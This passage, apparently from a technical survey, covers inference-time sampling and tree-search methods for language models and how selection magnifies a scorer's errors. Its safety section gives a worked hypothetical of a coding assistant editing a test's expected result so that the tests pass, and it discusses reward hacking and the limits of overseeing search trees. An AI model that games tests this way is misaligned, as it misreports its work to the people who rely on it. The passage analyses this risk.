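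### Sharpening without a reward model

The base model's own probabilities can replace the scorer. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in masked tokens over several passes, weighting particles by the model's confidence. Using four particles instead of one raised average scores on four benchmarks from 49.3 to 52.1 for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9 to 56.4 for Dream-7B.

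For ordinary language models, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution, which raises each complete answer's probability to a power α and renormalises:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

This is the tilted distribution with log *p* as the reward and α − 1 as the strength. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) stresses that it differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose an answer starts with "Factor" with probability 0.4 or "Expand" with probability 0.6. Only one continuation can follow "Factor", but six equally likely ones can follow "Expand", so each complete answer starting with "Expand" has a probability of 0.1. At α = 4, sampling from the power distribution gives the "Factor" answer 98 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when sampling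 at the corresponding temperature of 1/4.

Karan and Du sample from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The decoder repeatedly picks a position in its draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new ending with some probability. When the new ending is the same length as the old one, the decoder always accepts it if the base model gives it at least as high a probability. If the new ending is half as probable, the decoder accepts it one time in eight at α = 4. They report that this method needs no training or reward model, and that its single-answer accuracy is on a par with, and sometimes better than, that of a leading reinforcement learning method.

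All this rewriting is slow, and several later methods try to avoid it:

- *Power-SMC* (2026) uses particles instead and runs 7 to 40 times faster. It matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.
- *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximates the power distribution token by token, by adjusting low-temperature probabilities for how well each token's continuations are likely to turn out. It cuts the delay more than tenfold.
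- Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite only near tokens where the base model is uncertain, since rewriting nearly certain text changes little.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later tested the original algorithm on harder problems and found little benefit. The test used Qwen3-4B-Base, with 16 blocks per answer and 10 rewriting steps per block. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

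| AIME problems | Greedy | Ordinary sampling (temperature 0.6) | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With eight answers per problem, power sampling produced 33 correct answers in 2025, compared with 23 for ordinary sampling. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetitive text tends to be highly probable under a language model, so sharpening can favour it. A version that rewrote only at selected positions reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 30 to 24 per cent. Sharpening helps only when the base model's most probable answers tend to be right, and on these problems they were usually wrong.

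### How small value errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which a value model looks accurate but token-level control still fails on long answers.

In their example of a slight bias, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The target therefore gives *a* and *b* equal probability at every position. The value model is exact except that it overrates any fragment ending in *a* by, say, 10 per cent. The decoder then writes *a* 52.4 per cent of the time.

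The value model's error never exceeds 10 per cent, however long the text, but the decoder repeats the bias at every letter. The expected excess of a's therefore grows in proportion to the length *H*, while chance variation in their number grows only with √*H*. The ratio of the two grows with √*H*, and so does the total variation distance from the target, until it nears its maximum of 1. The distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.37 at 400 and 0.98 at 10,000.

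In the other example, the value estimate is one step late. The base model writes random bits, and the reward is the fraction that are 1. At the chosen strength, the target makes each bit 1 with probability 0.73. The value model gives every fragment the correct value of the fragment one bit shorter. Both candidates for the next bit then have the same value, so the decoder doesn't favor either and reproduces the base model. Something similar can happen in real text if a mistake becomes obvious only at the end of a sentence.

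These failures depend on the type of error. If the value model is exactly right for a slightly different reward, its errors at successive tokens are consistent with each other and do not grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why implicitly learned value functions, which have this property by construction, seem to guide the choice of individual tokens better than separately trained ones.

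### A random walk that can delete tokens

Their algorithm, VGB, uses late information by going back. It treats generation as a walk on a tree whose nodes are fragments. From each fragment, the walk can add a token or delete the last one, with weights

$$\text{add } v:\; p(v \mid x, y)\, \hat V(x, y v) \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last token}:\; \hat V(x, y)$$

where $\hat V$ is the learned estimate of *W*. In the version they analyse, the walk also pauses half the time, which simplifies the proof.

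If the values are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one, so the walk moves back half the time. With the delayed values from the random-bits example, it deletes the last bit 65 per cent of the time if that bit was 0 and 41 per cent if it was 1. The delayed values therefore still steer the text towards 1s.

VGB tolerates errors in the estimated values of unfinished fragments because they affect only how long the walk takes. In the long run, the walk moves from a fragment to its parent as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the fragment's base probability times its estimated value. A complete answer's only neighbour is its parent, so the time the walk spends at the answer is proportional to the answer's base probability times its final score. If the final scores are exact, complete answers appear in the proportions of the tilted distribution.

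Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works efficiently if the exact score of a complete answer is available and every value estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Up to logarithmic factors, the walk then needs about *H*²(1 + ε)⁴ moves for the complete answers it produces to be close to the target. The walk may stop at an unfinished fragment and have to restart, which brings the total to about *H*³. A modified walk reduces this to about *H*². For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly a million moves instead of a thousand, and they must happen one after another. Particle filtering takes only *H* rounds because it can extend all its particles in parallel.

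They also prove a weaker guarantee that does not require exact final scores, only a limit on the average size of the errors. The walk then takes on the order of *H*⁵ moves, and VGB gives most target answers a reasonable share of their target probability. The average must be over text from the target. A small average error on the base model's own text is not enough, because the value model could be uninformative on a branch that the base model rarely takes and the target often does. This matters in practice because developers usually train value models on the base model's text.

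In the experiments, the walk stopped at the first complete answer, which saves time but can bias the results. One task was to complete strings of nested brackets. The researchers trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then gave it the start of a string written in round ones. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method, where the methods had no access to the true rewards.

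| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level control | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 at every token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB took 23 times as many steps as token-level control, but it made far fewer mistakes and kept its answers varied. Picking the best of eight tokens was slightly more accurate and took fewer steps, but it produced only 18 different correct answers. Adding momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. This removed most of the extra steps, but in a separate test it also removed VGB's advantage in matching the target distribution.

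Another task was to write a sentence without the letter "e", using Qwen2.5-0.5B. The base model succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. A decoder that simply blocked tokens containing the letter wrote about buying "two hamburgars", because it had started a word it could no longer finish correctly. VGB can delete such a start, and GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences more coherent on average. These tests used small models and short texts, so they do not show that the method would need only a manageable amount of computation for long reasoning.

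### Sampling and maximising

VGB and sequential Monte Carlo aim to sample answers from the tilted distribution, while a maximiser searches for the single highest-scoring answer. Which approach is safer depends on where the scorer makes mistakes.

Suppose one base answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the scorer wrongly gives it 1.0 while every sound answer gets 0.9. Exact sampling at strength 4 multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e^0.4, so one appears about 0.15 per cent of the time. A perfect maximiser returns a flawed answer every time. Sampling is safer here because a small error in the score only slightly changes how often flawed answers appear.

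If the scorer reliably ranks harmful answers below harmless ones, maximising is safer. In the earlier example with a perfect scorer, exact tilting at strength 4 reduced harmful answers from 10 per cent to only about 0.2 per cent. Best-of-16 would return a harmful answer only if all 16 candidates were harmful, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Maximising also suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as code with thorough tests, because any answer that passes will do.

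Choosing the highest-valued option at every step can fail even when the values are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, answers are 20 random bits. An answer whose first bit is 1 always earns a reward of about 0.002, while one whose first bit is 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and nothing otherwise. The average reward is twice as high after a first bit of 1, so beam search, which keeps only the highest-valued partial answers, drops every answer that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512. Sampling answers in proportion to their base probability times their reward earns a reward of 1 a third of the time.

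On real mathematics problems, however, less accurate sampling could produce more correct answers. When Golowich and colleagues made their process reward model's scores more extreme on ten MATH-500 problems, particle filtering often moved further from the target distribution but solved the problems more often. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. Losing some correct ones matters little when one correct solution is enough. Particle filters for mathematics also commonly return the highest-scoring particle instead of a random one. They therefore sample while writing but maximise the score at the end, so an answer that the scorer overrates can still be chosen.

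## Tree search: looking ahead before committing

Particle filters and VGB move between partial answers at random. Tree search records the continuations it has tried and uses their scores to decide which to extend next, so it can check where a choice leads before adding it to the answer.

### Beam search

Value-guided beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, W. At each step, the decoder samples *b* continuations of each one, scores them all, and keeps the W with the highest values. With W = 1, this is blockwise selection. For an answer of 16 steps with W = 4 and *b* = 4, the decoder scores about 256 candidates.

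Beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Suppose a beam holds four partial solutions to a maths problem, and the scorer gives 0.8 to one with a wrong substitution and 0.7 to each of the three sound ones. If four continuations of the wrong one also score 0.8, they fill the beam. The search can then only keep extending the error, as *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

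### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can go back to earlier branches. It is best known from AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, adapted it to text. To choose each token, their decoder builds a tree with the text so far at its root, and repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest selection score, until reaching a node that the search has not explored.
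2. **Expand.** Run the base model on that node and add its most probable next tokens as new children.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the node with the value model, or with the actual reward if the text is finished.
4. **Back up.** Update the visit count and average value of every node on the path back to the root.

The selection score of a child *a* is

$$Q(a) + c\, p(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where *Q(a)* is the child's average value so far, *p(a)* is its prior (the base model's probability for that token), *N* is the number of visits to the current node, and *n(a)* is the number of visits to the child. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for children that the base model considers likely but the search has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets its weight.

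Suppose the current node has 9 visits and *c* = 1.

| Child | Prior | Average value | Visits | Exploration bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.7 × 3/9 = 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

The search explores the second child, which brings the parent to 10 visits and raises the first child's score slightly to 0.65. If the new evaluation is 0.2, the second child's average falls to 0.35 and its score to 0.56, so the next simulation returns to the first child. If the new evaluation is 0.8, the second child's score is 0.86 and the search visits it again.

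After a set number of simulations, the decoder either picks the most visited token or samples a token with probability proportional to its visit count raised to a power. Visit counts are steadier than average values, since a child with one lucky evaluation has a high average but only one visit.

The prior keeps the search close to text that the base model would write, but its influence fades as the number of simulations grows. If a child keeps a constant share of the visits, its bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so running 100 times as many simulations makes the bonus a tenth as large. Running more simulations therefore has much the same effect as raising the steering strength in token-level control.

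### Tokens, sentences and reasoning steps

A node can add one token, one sentence or one step of reasoning. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) used sentences for the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Each tree had up to 20 children per node and a depth of 4, which allows at most 160,000 paths. For chat replies they used tokens, with up to 50 children per node and a depth of 64, which allows about 10^109 paths.

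Sentence trees are shallower, but they contain only the sentences that the decoder sampled. If none of the 20 is the right next step, the search cannot find it. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of children from 6 to 50 in the Game of 24, accuracy rose from 41.6 to 74.5 per cent.

The best chunk size depends on the task. In *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), Ding, Wang and colleagues generally got the best results with single tokens when steering sentiment, and with slightly longer chunks when writing summaries. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during training, compared chunks of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens on reasoning problems and found the best balance at 256. Longer chunks gave the tree fewer branches and made it less likely to contain a correct solution.

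Some methods treat a whole solution as one node. In these methods, moving along a branch means rewriting the solution instead of extending it, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Early results

Training with PPO produces a value model alongside the tuned language model, because the algorithm has to predict rewards from partial answers. Developers usually discard the value model, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to guide search on the tuned model, running 50 simulations for each token.

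In one test, the model had to continue negative prompts in a positive way. It succeeded 52 per cent of the time with ordinary sampling and 87 per cent with search. In a toxicity test, search lowered the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations from 0.188 to 0.124. The gain was smaller for a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, where search raised the win rate in human comparisons by 5 percentage points. Choosing among the top tokens by value alone, without search, roughly halved the chatbot's average reward.

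Best-of-50 succeeded only 51 per cent of the time on the positive-continuation test, no better than a single sample. This is surprisingly low, because if a typical prompt gave a positive continuation half the time, 50 attempts would almost always include one. Either success varied greatly between prompts, or the value model, which also chose among the 50 samples, was poor at comparing finished texts. Best-of-N with a good reward model might have come much closer to matching tree search.

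Search was also slow. Liu and colleagues estimate that search with 50 simulations per token takes about 100 times as long as plain decoding, although reusing parts of the tree for the next token reduces this.

Feng and colleagues made a stricter comparison by giving repeated sampling about as many tokens as tree search. They fine-tuned a model on each task, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the first three tasks in the table and a small GPT-2 for the other two. For the sampling column, they used a reward model to weight the votes for each answer in the first three tasks and to choose the best candidate in the last two. The final column gives tokens per problem, or runs of the model for chat replies.

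| Task | Greedy decoding | Tree search | Repeated sampling | Tokens or runs, search / sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems, % correct | 41.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 561 / 500 |
| Game of 24, % correct | 12.7 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 412 / 684 |
| Logic puzzles, % correct | 48.8 | 99.4 | 83.2 | 190 / 273 |
| Chat replies, reward | 0.32 | 2.22 | 1.52 | 186 / 580 |
| Chess endgames, % won | 58.1 | 96.9 | 73.8 | 797 / 782 |

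Search had no advantage on school word problems but a clear advantage on other tasks, especially chess, where a move's value may become apparent only many moves later.

The choice of scorer made an even larger difference. In the Game of 24, a simple search guided by the trained value model solved 64.8 per cent of problems. When the researchers instead prompted GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, to rate the partial solutions, the same search solved 21.0 per cent.

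### Tree search for alignment

Later work applied tree search to general chat models. *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARWIN, which uses a reward model to guide the search. DARWIN outperformed best-of-N and ARGS on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two benchmarks for chat assistants, and performed about as well as models trained on human preferences.

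Ding and colleagues use a larger model to propose continuations and two small models, one with alignment training and one without, to score them. The score is the log-ratio of the small models' probabilities, as described earlier. The exploration bonus grows with the larger model's uncertainty, so the search tries more alternatives where the next token is less predictable.

Their search gives each node the highest value among its children instead of the average. With Llama 3 8B, averaging lowered the score for summaries from 2.18 to 1.46. But taking the maximum passes on the scorer's errors in full. If ten continuations are equally good and the scorer overrates one by 0.5, the parent's average rises by 0.05 and its maximum by 0.5. In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks such as code, where a program can test the result, and the average for tasks where scores vary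 more.

In a test of instruction-following, a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models guided eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two separate reward models graded the answers. Under both graders, tree search scored highest for six of the eight models. Beam search over chunks of text scored highest for the other two, so the ability to go back did not always help with ordinary instructions.

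### Making search faster and narrower

Each simulation in a tree search depends on the results of earlier ones, unlike the candidates in best-of-N. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* that a few hard problems can therefore hold up a whole server. Their system runs several simulations in parallel and counts unfinished ones as visits, so that the simulations don't all follow the same path. In the worked example above, four parallel simulations would all go to the second child without this adjustment, but with it the fourth would go to the first.

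The system also abandons searches that are unlikely to succeed. Its process reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores, so adding a step can never raise it. If the threshold for an acceptable solution is 0.3 and every branch has fallen below that, the search can safely stop. This rule applied to only about 5 per cent of searches on a set of competition problems, so the researchers relaxed it to ignore branches with a poor first step. The relaxed rule can occasionally stop a search that would have succeeded. Overall, the system reduced the 99th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 1 per cent of requests exceed, by a factor of up to 2.83, with no loss of accuracy.

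Xu and colleagues address another problem, which is that an unrestricted tree grows exponentially with depth. With four children per node, a tree of 16 steps has more than four billion possible endings, so a search with a limited budget spends most of it on the first few steps. Their method, width-limited tree search, keeps at most W nodes at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can extend only nodes at that depth or deeper, which forces it towards complete answers. If D is the maximum depth and N the number of complete answers wanted, the basic method generates at most

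$$W D + N$$

nodes. With W = 8, D = 16 and N = 16, that is 144.

The full version also deletes the remaining branches that share a finished answer's opening, which makes room for different approaches, and stops early when enough finished answers agree. Backtracking was important to its success. In tests on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with Qwen3-14B, 110 of the 111 correct results came after the search had backtracked at least once, and 19 came after it had already reached a wrong final answer.

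### Comparisons at similar cost

The next table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-14B on the two AIME sets, a coding benchmark and a set of logic puzzles. Xu and colleagues chose settings that used similar numbers of tokens.

| Method | Average accuracy | Generated tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 31.5% | – |
| Best-of-10 | 39.4% | 22,100 |
| Beam search | 41.3% | 20,800 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 38.7% | 32,900 |
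| Width-limited search, basic | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| Width-limited search, full | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Standard Monte Carlo tree search did slightly worse than best-of-10 and used about 50 per cent more tokens. With 115,000 tokens it reached 41.2 per cent, about the same as beam search with 20,800. The basic width-limited search was only 0.4 points ahead of beam search. That is too little to mean much, since best-of-16 scored 0.6 points lower than best-of-10 in the same experiments. The full version had a clear lead. It used about 40 per cent more tokens than beam search, but beam search did no better with 47,900 tokens, when it sampled four continuations of each partial answer instead of two.

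These counts include the tokens used to write answers but not those used to score them, even though the scorer was the same model and reasoned at length before each judgement. Best-of-10 needs ten judgements per problem, while tree search needs one for every node. Methods with equal token counts in the table can therefore differ in computation, and the true comparison is less favourable to search.

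Running times followed a similar pattern. With Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller, faster scorer, best-of-16 took an average of 1.2 seconds per problem, beam search 2.7, width-limited search 8.3 and Monte Carlo tree search 15.6. Width-limited search was 8 points more accurate than best-of-16, while Monte Carlo tree search was only 2 points more accurate.

Kim and colleagues report better results for Monte Carlo tree search, which used fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate. They ran 12 simulations per problem, whereas Xu and colleagues ran 32 in the table's comparison and 128 in their main one. Monte Carlo tree search may therefore be competitive when it can stop early but wasteful when it has a large budget to use up.

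A better scorer often helped more than a better search method. When Xu and colleagues replaced Llama's specialised scorer with Llama's own judgements, every method lost between 14 and 17 points. The gap between the best search method and best-of-16 was 8 points with the specialised scorer and 5 with Llama's own judgements.

### Long reasoning instead of a tree

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both tree search and process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, and gave up on both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why. It gives three problems with process reward models:

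- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- Judging whether a step is correct is also hard. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking during training, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek had hoped to improve its model repeatedly by training on the results of tree search, as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, had done for board games. But text has far more possible continuations than chess. DeepSeek kept the search manageable by limiting how far each node could expand, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on an accurate value model, which was difficult to train, so DeepSeek did not achieve the repeated improvement it wanted.

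These failures occurred in training. According to the same report, tree search can improve answers at inference time when a good value model is already available, and process reward models are useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. The report also notes that the failures do not prove either approach unworkable.

DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, the first version, a program checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, but didn't score the individual steps. During training, the model's solutions grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, the word "wait" became much more common as the model began to reconsider earlier steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with a single answer, and reached 86.7 per cent with a vote over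 several answers.

Long reasoning of this kind does much of what a search tree does. The model tries an approach, notices a problem and returns to an earlier point, within one continuous text. The model needs no separate scorer when it answers. It can also use what it found in earlier attempts, whereas branches in most search trees affect one another only through their scores.

Comparing two of these reports suggests that search over short-form reasoning is a poor substitute for training a model to reason at length. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions got 69.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem. Xu and colleagues' full width-limited search got 46.0 per cent with Qwen3-14B, whose long-reasoning mode they had switched off for writing answers. This is not a controlled test, because the underlying models differ and the two experiments used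 different amounts of computation. It is less clear whether search adds much to a model that already reasons at length.

As of late 2026, tree search is therefore a specialised tool for language models. Its best versions can beat repeated sampling by several points when the scorer is good, but they take longer and call the scorer many more times. Wei and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40 per cent over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, though greedy decoding is a weak baseline. For open-ended writing they find only marginal gains over strong decoding methods, and for easy problems they recommend simpler methods such as re-ranking a few samples.

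### Domains with an exact checker

Tree search has an advantage in formal mathematics because programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a precise language. The search therefore does not depend on a learned scorer to decide whether a proof is right.

AlphaProof is the best-known example. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a system that combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and trains itself to prove statements in Lean. AlphaProof and a geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Nature*.

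*NanoProof* (2026) is an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search. One part of the model proposes tactics, which are commands that transform a goal into simpler goals, and another predicts how much work remains. Lean runs each tactic immediately, and the search discards any that fail.

The tree has two kinds of node. At an OR node, the search can choose among several tactics and needs only one to succeed. At an AND node, a tactic has split the goal into several parts, and the search must prove all of them. NanoProof's reward is minus the depth of the finished proof tree, so an AND node takes the value of its hardest part. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals with predicted depths of 3 and 7, and another leaves a single goal of depth 6. Counting the tactic itself as one level, the first has a value of −8 and the second −7. The second looks better because the first tactic's easy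 goal doesn't offset its harder one.

Errors in the predicted values can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but they can't make an invalid proof pass Lean's check. Searching more is therefore much less risky here than with a learned reward model. The search can also sample new tactics at nodes it has already expanded, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of options at each node, as the sentence trees described earlier were.

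Other recent provers use a similar approach. *Aristotle* (2025) also combines Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function, and can use a proof in ordinary language as a guide. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) searches over proof plans in ordinary language and uses Lean only to supply a reward.

The software around an exact checker may contain a mistake, and a search that tries thousands of tactics is more likely to find it than a person who writes one proof. *Reap* (2026), which runs its search inside Lean, guards against this by restoring the original goal, replaying the chosen tactics and submitting the finished proof to Lean's ordinary checks. *Reward-Oracle MCTS* also argues for auditing proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Neither precaution helps if the formal statement differs from the theorem people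 wanted to prove.

### Lookahead and unintended routes

Tree search also raises a safety concern. A decoder without lookahead tends to miss a route whose first steps earn no reward. Tree search can find such a route because it carries the reward at the end back to the first step. This helps it find ingenious proofs, but it also finds routes that earn a high score in ways the designers did not intend.

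Suppose a coding assistant gets a reward when a program passes its tests, but the bug is too hard for it to fix. It can still earn the reward in three steps: opening the test file, changing the expected result and rerunning the tests. If the base model takes each step 5 per cent of the time, it completes all three once in 8,000 attempts, and best-of-10 finds this route about 0.12 per cent of the time. A search that draws 10 candidates for each step, and looks far enough ahead to keep the ones that lead to the reward, finds it (1 − 0.95¹⁰)³ of the time, or about 6.5 per cent, which is roughly 50 times as often as best-of-10.

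Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead a model to produce harmful text that direct decoding would not have produced, especially if someone tampers with the value model. In their experiments, search made the text less toxic because the scorer penalised toxicity, so the danger depends on what the scorer rewards. There is still little direct evidence that deeper search leads language models to harmful routes, and in the tests above, extra search often failed to improve even the intended result. This limits the risk for now, but it will limit it less as search methods and value models improve.

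The main reply to this concern is that an explicit tree is easier to inspect and limit than planning inside a model. The decoder can record every branch it considers, with each branch's score and number of visits. An operator can limit the tree's depth, width and number of simulations, or delete a dangerous branch and everything below it. A model that reasons at length also considers alternatives, but it doesn't score them separately, and the operator's most direct control is a limit on the length of the reasoning.

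Inspection has practical limits, though. With 50 simulations per token, a 200-token answer involves about 10,000 evaluations, too many for a person to read. The scores show which branches the value model rated highly, but not why. And if each node contains several hundred tokens, the model can do a good deal of planning within a single node.

Limiting the size of the tree also restricts how much the search can change the model's output less than it might seem. The width-limited search with at most 144 nodes can draw up to eight continuations of its preferred branch at each depth, so each step can make a continuation up to eight times as likely. These factors multiply, as in blockwise selection, so over 16 steps the search could make an answer up to 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, times as likely, while best-of-144 could make it at most 144 times as likely.

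Limiting the size of the tree therefore controls how much compute a search uses much better than it controls what the search can find. Checking every node with a separate safety classifier would restrict the results more directly. But if the scorer gives high scores to a harmful outcome, the search will concentrate on whichever harmful branches the classifier misses.

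## How selection magnifies a scorer's errors

A decoder that favours high scores also favours answers whose scores are too high. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the winner is often the one who overestimated most and so pays too much. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-N, where the highest-scoring candidate tends to be one that the scorer has overrated.

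### The winner's curse

Suppose the true quality of a base model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. On average, the best-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.5 above the mean, but only 1.25 of that is quality and the rest is error. With 1,000 answers, the top score rises to about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error.

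Because of the winner's curse, the score overstates the improvement in both cases, and by more with 1,000 answers than with 16. An operator therefore can't use the winning score to measure how much selection has helped. Even so, more selection isn't harmful in this example, because true quality keeps rising with N.

Over-optimisation requires a worse kind of error, in which quality falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a scorer ranks the bottom 95 per cent of answers correctly, and their true reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.95. In the top 5 per cent, true reward falls steadily from 0.95 to 0 as the score rises. The average true reward is 0.475 for a plain sample and 0.72 for best-of-6, which is the highest for any N. From N = 31 onwards, best-of-N does worse than no selection, and at N = 100 its average is 0.19.

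### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

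$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

The gold score in the best-of-N formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The decline can be slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the peak came at N = 100, or 3.6 nats, the whole gain would be lost at 14.5 nats, which takes about five million samples. The reversed scorer in the example above does damage much sooner, so the formula describes the proxies that Gao and colleagues trained and is not a general law.

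### When true reward turns

Khalaf and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason for the single peak. They replace each score with its percentile rank *u* among the base model's answers and write *g(u)* for the true reward at that rank. They prove that as N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. They distinguish four regimes by the slope of *g* at the lowest and highest ranks.

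| Regime | True reward near the lowest scores | True reward near the highest scores | Average true reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with score | Rises with score | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises with score | Falls with score | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls with score | Rises with score | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls with score | Falls with score | Falls |

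The reason is easiest to see from the rate at which the average changes with N. Integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dN}\,\mathbb{E}_N[g] = \int_0^1 g'(u)\; u^N \log\frac{1}{u}\; du$$

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of *g*. As N grows, the factor $u^N$ shifts the weight towards the highest ranks. If *g* rises and then falls, the positive slopes outweigh the negative ones at first. The negative slopes may outweigh the positive ones at some larger N, and if they do, they continue to do so for every N beyond that.

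The theorem as published is too general. It allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the argument above works only if *g* itself turns at most once. For example, *g(u)* = 28*u* − 50*u*² + 26*u*³ rises, dips and rises again. Its slope is positive at both ends, so according to the table the average should improve steadily. Instead, the average turns twice, going from 3.83 at N = 1 to 4.07 at N = 2, 3.79 at N = 10 and 3.95 at N = 100. A real scorer could behave like this if it rated ordinary and excellent answers accurately but overrated a group in between.

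### Tuning against known rewards

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the turning point. The operator collects a sample of answers, each with the scorer's score and either the true reward or a score from a much better judge. The algorithm converts the scorer's scores to percentile ranks and finds the N at which the average true reward stops changing. It can also tune best-of-Poisson or the strength of soft best-of-N. For soft best-of-N with many samples, the best strength is the one at which true reward and rank are uncorrelated among the answers the decoder would return.

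Khalaf and colleagues first tested it on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, using a scorer altered to be wrong only about the highest-scoring responses. When higher scores within the top 5 per cent meant lower true reward, soft best-of-N with a tuned strength achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of these scorers produced the familiar peak, and tuning the strength located it. Others matched the larger model's preferences so poorly that the best strength was zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

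HedgeTune chooses one setting for all prompts that resemble its calibration sample, although the best N may vary from prompt to prompt. The true curve can also turn more than once, so an algorithm that looks for a single turning point might settle on the trough near N = 11 in the cubic example. An operator with the calibration data can avoid this by plotting the whole curve.

### A bound with two competing terms

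An operator often knows roughly how accurate a scorer is on ordinary answers but not where its errors lie. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how badly best-of-N can do in that situation. They measure the scorer's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error on answers from the base model *p*. They measure success by regret, which is how far the decoder's average true reward falls short of that of some better distribution *q\**. Their coverage coefficient is

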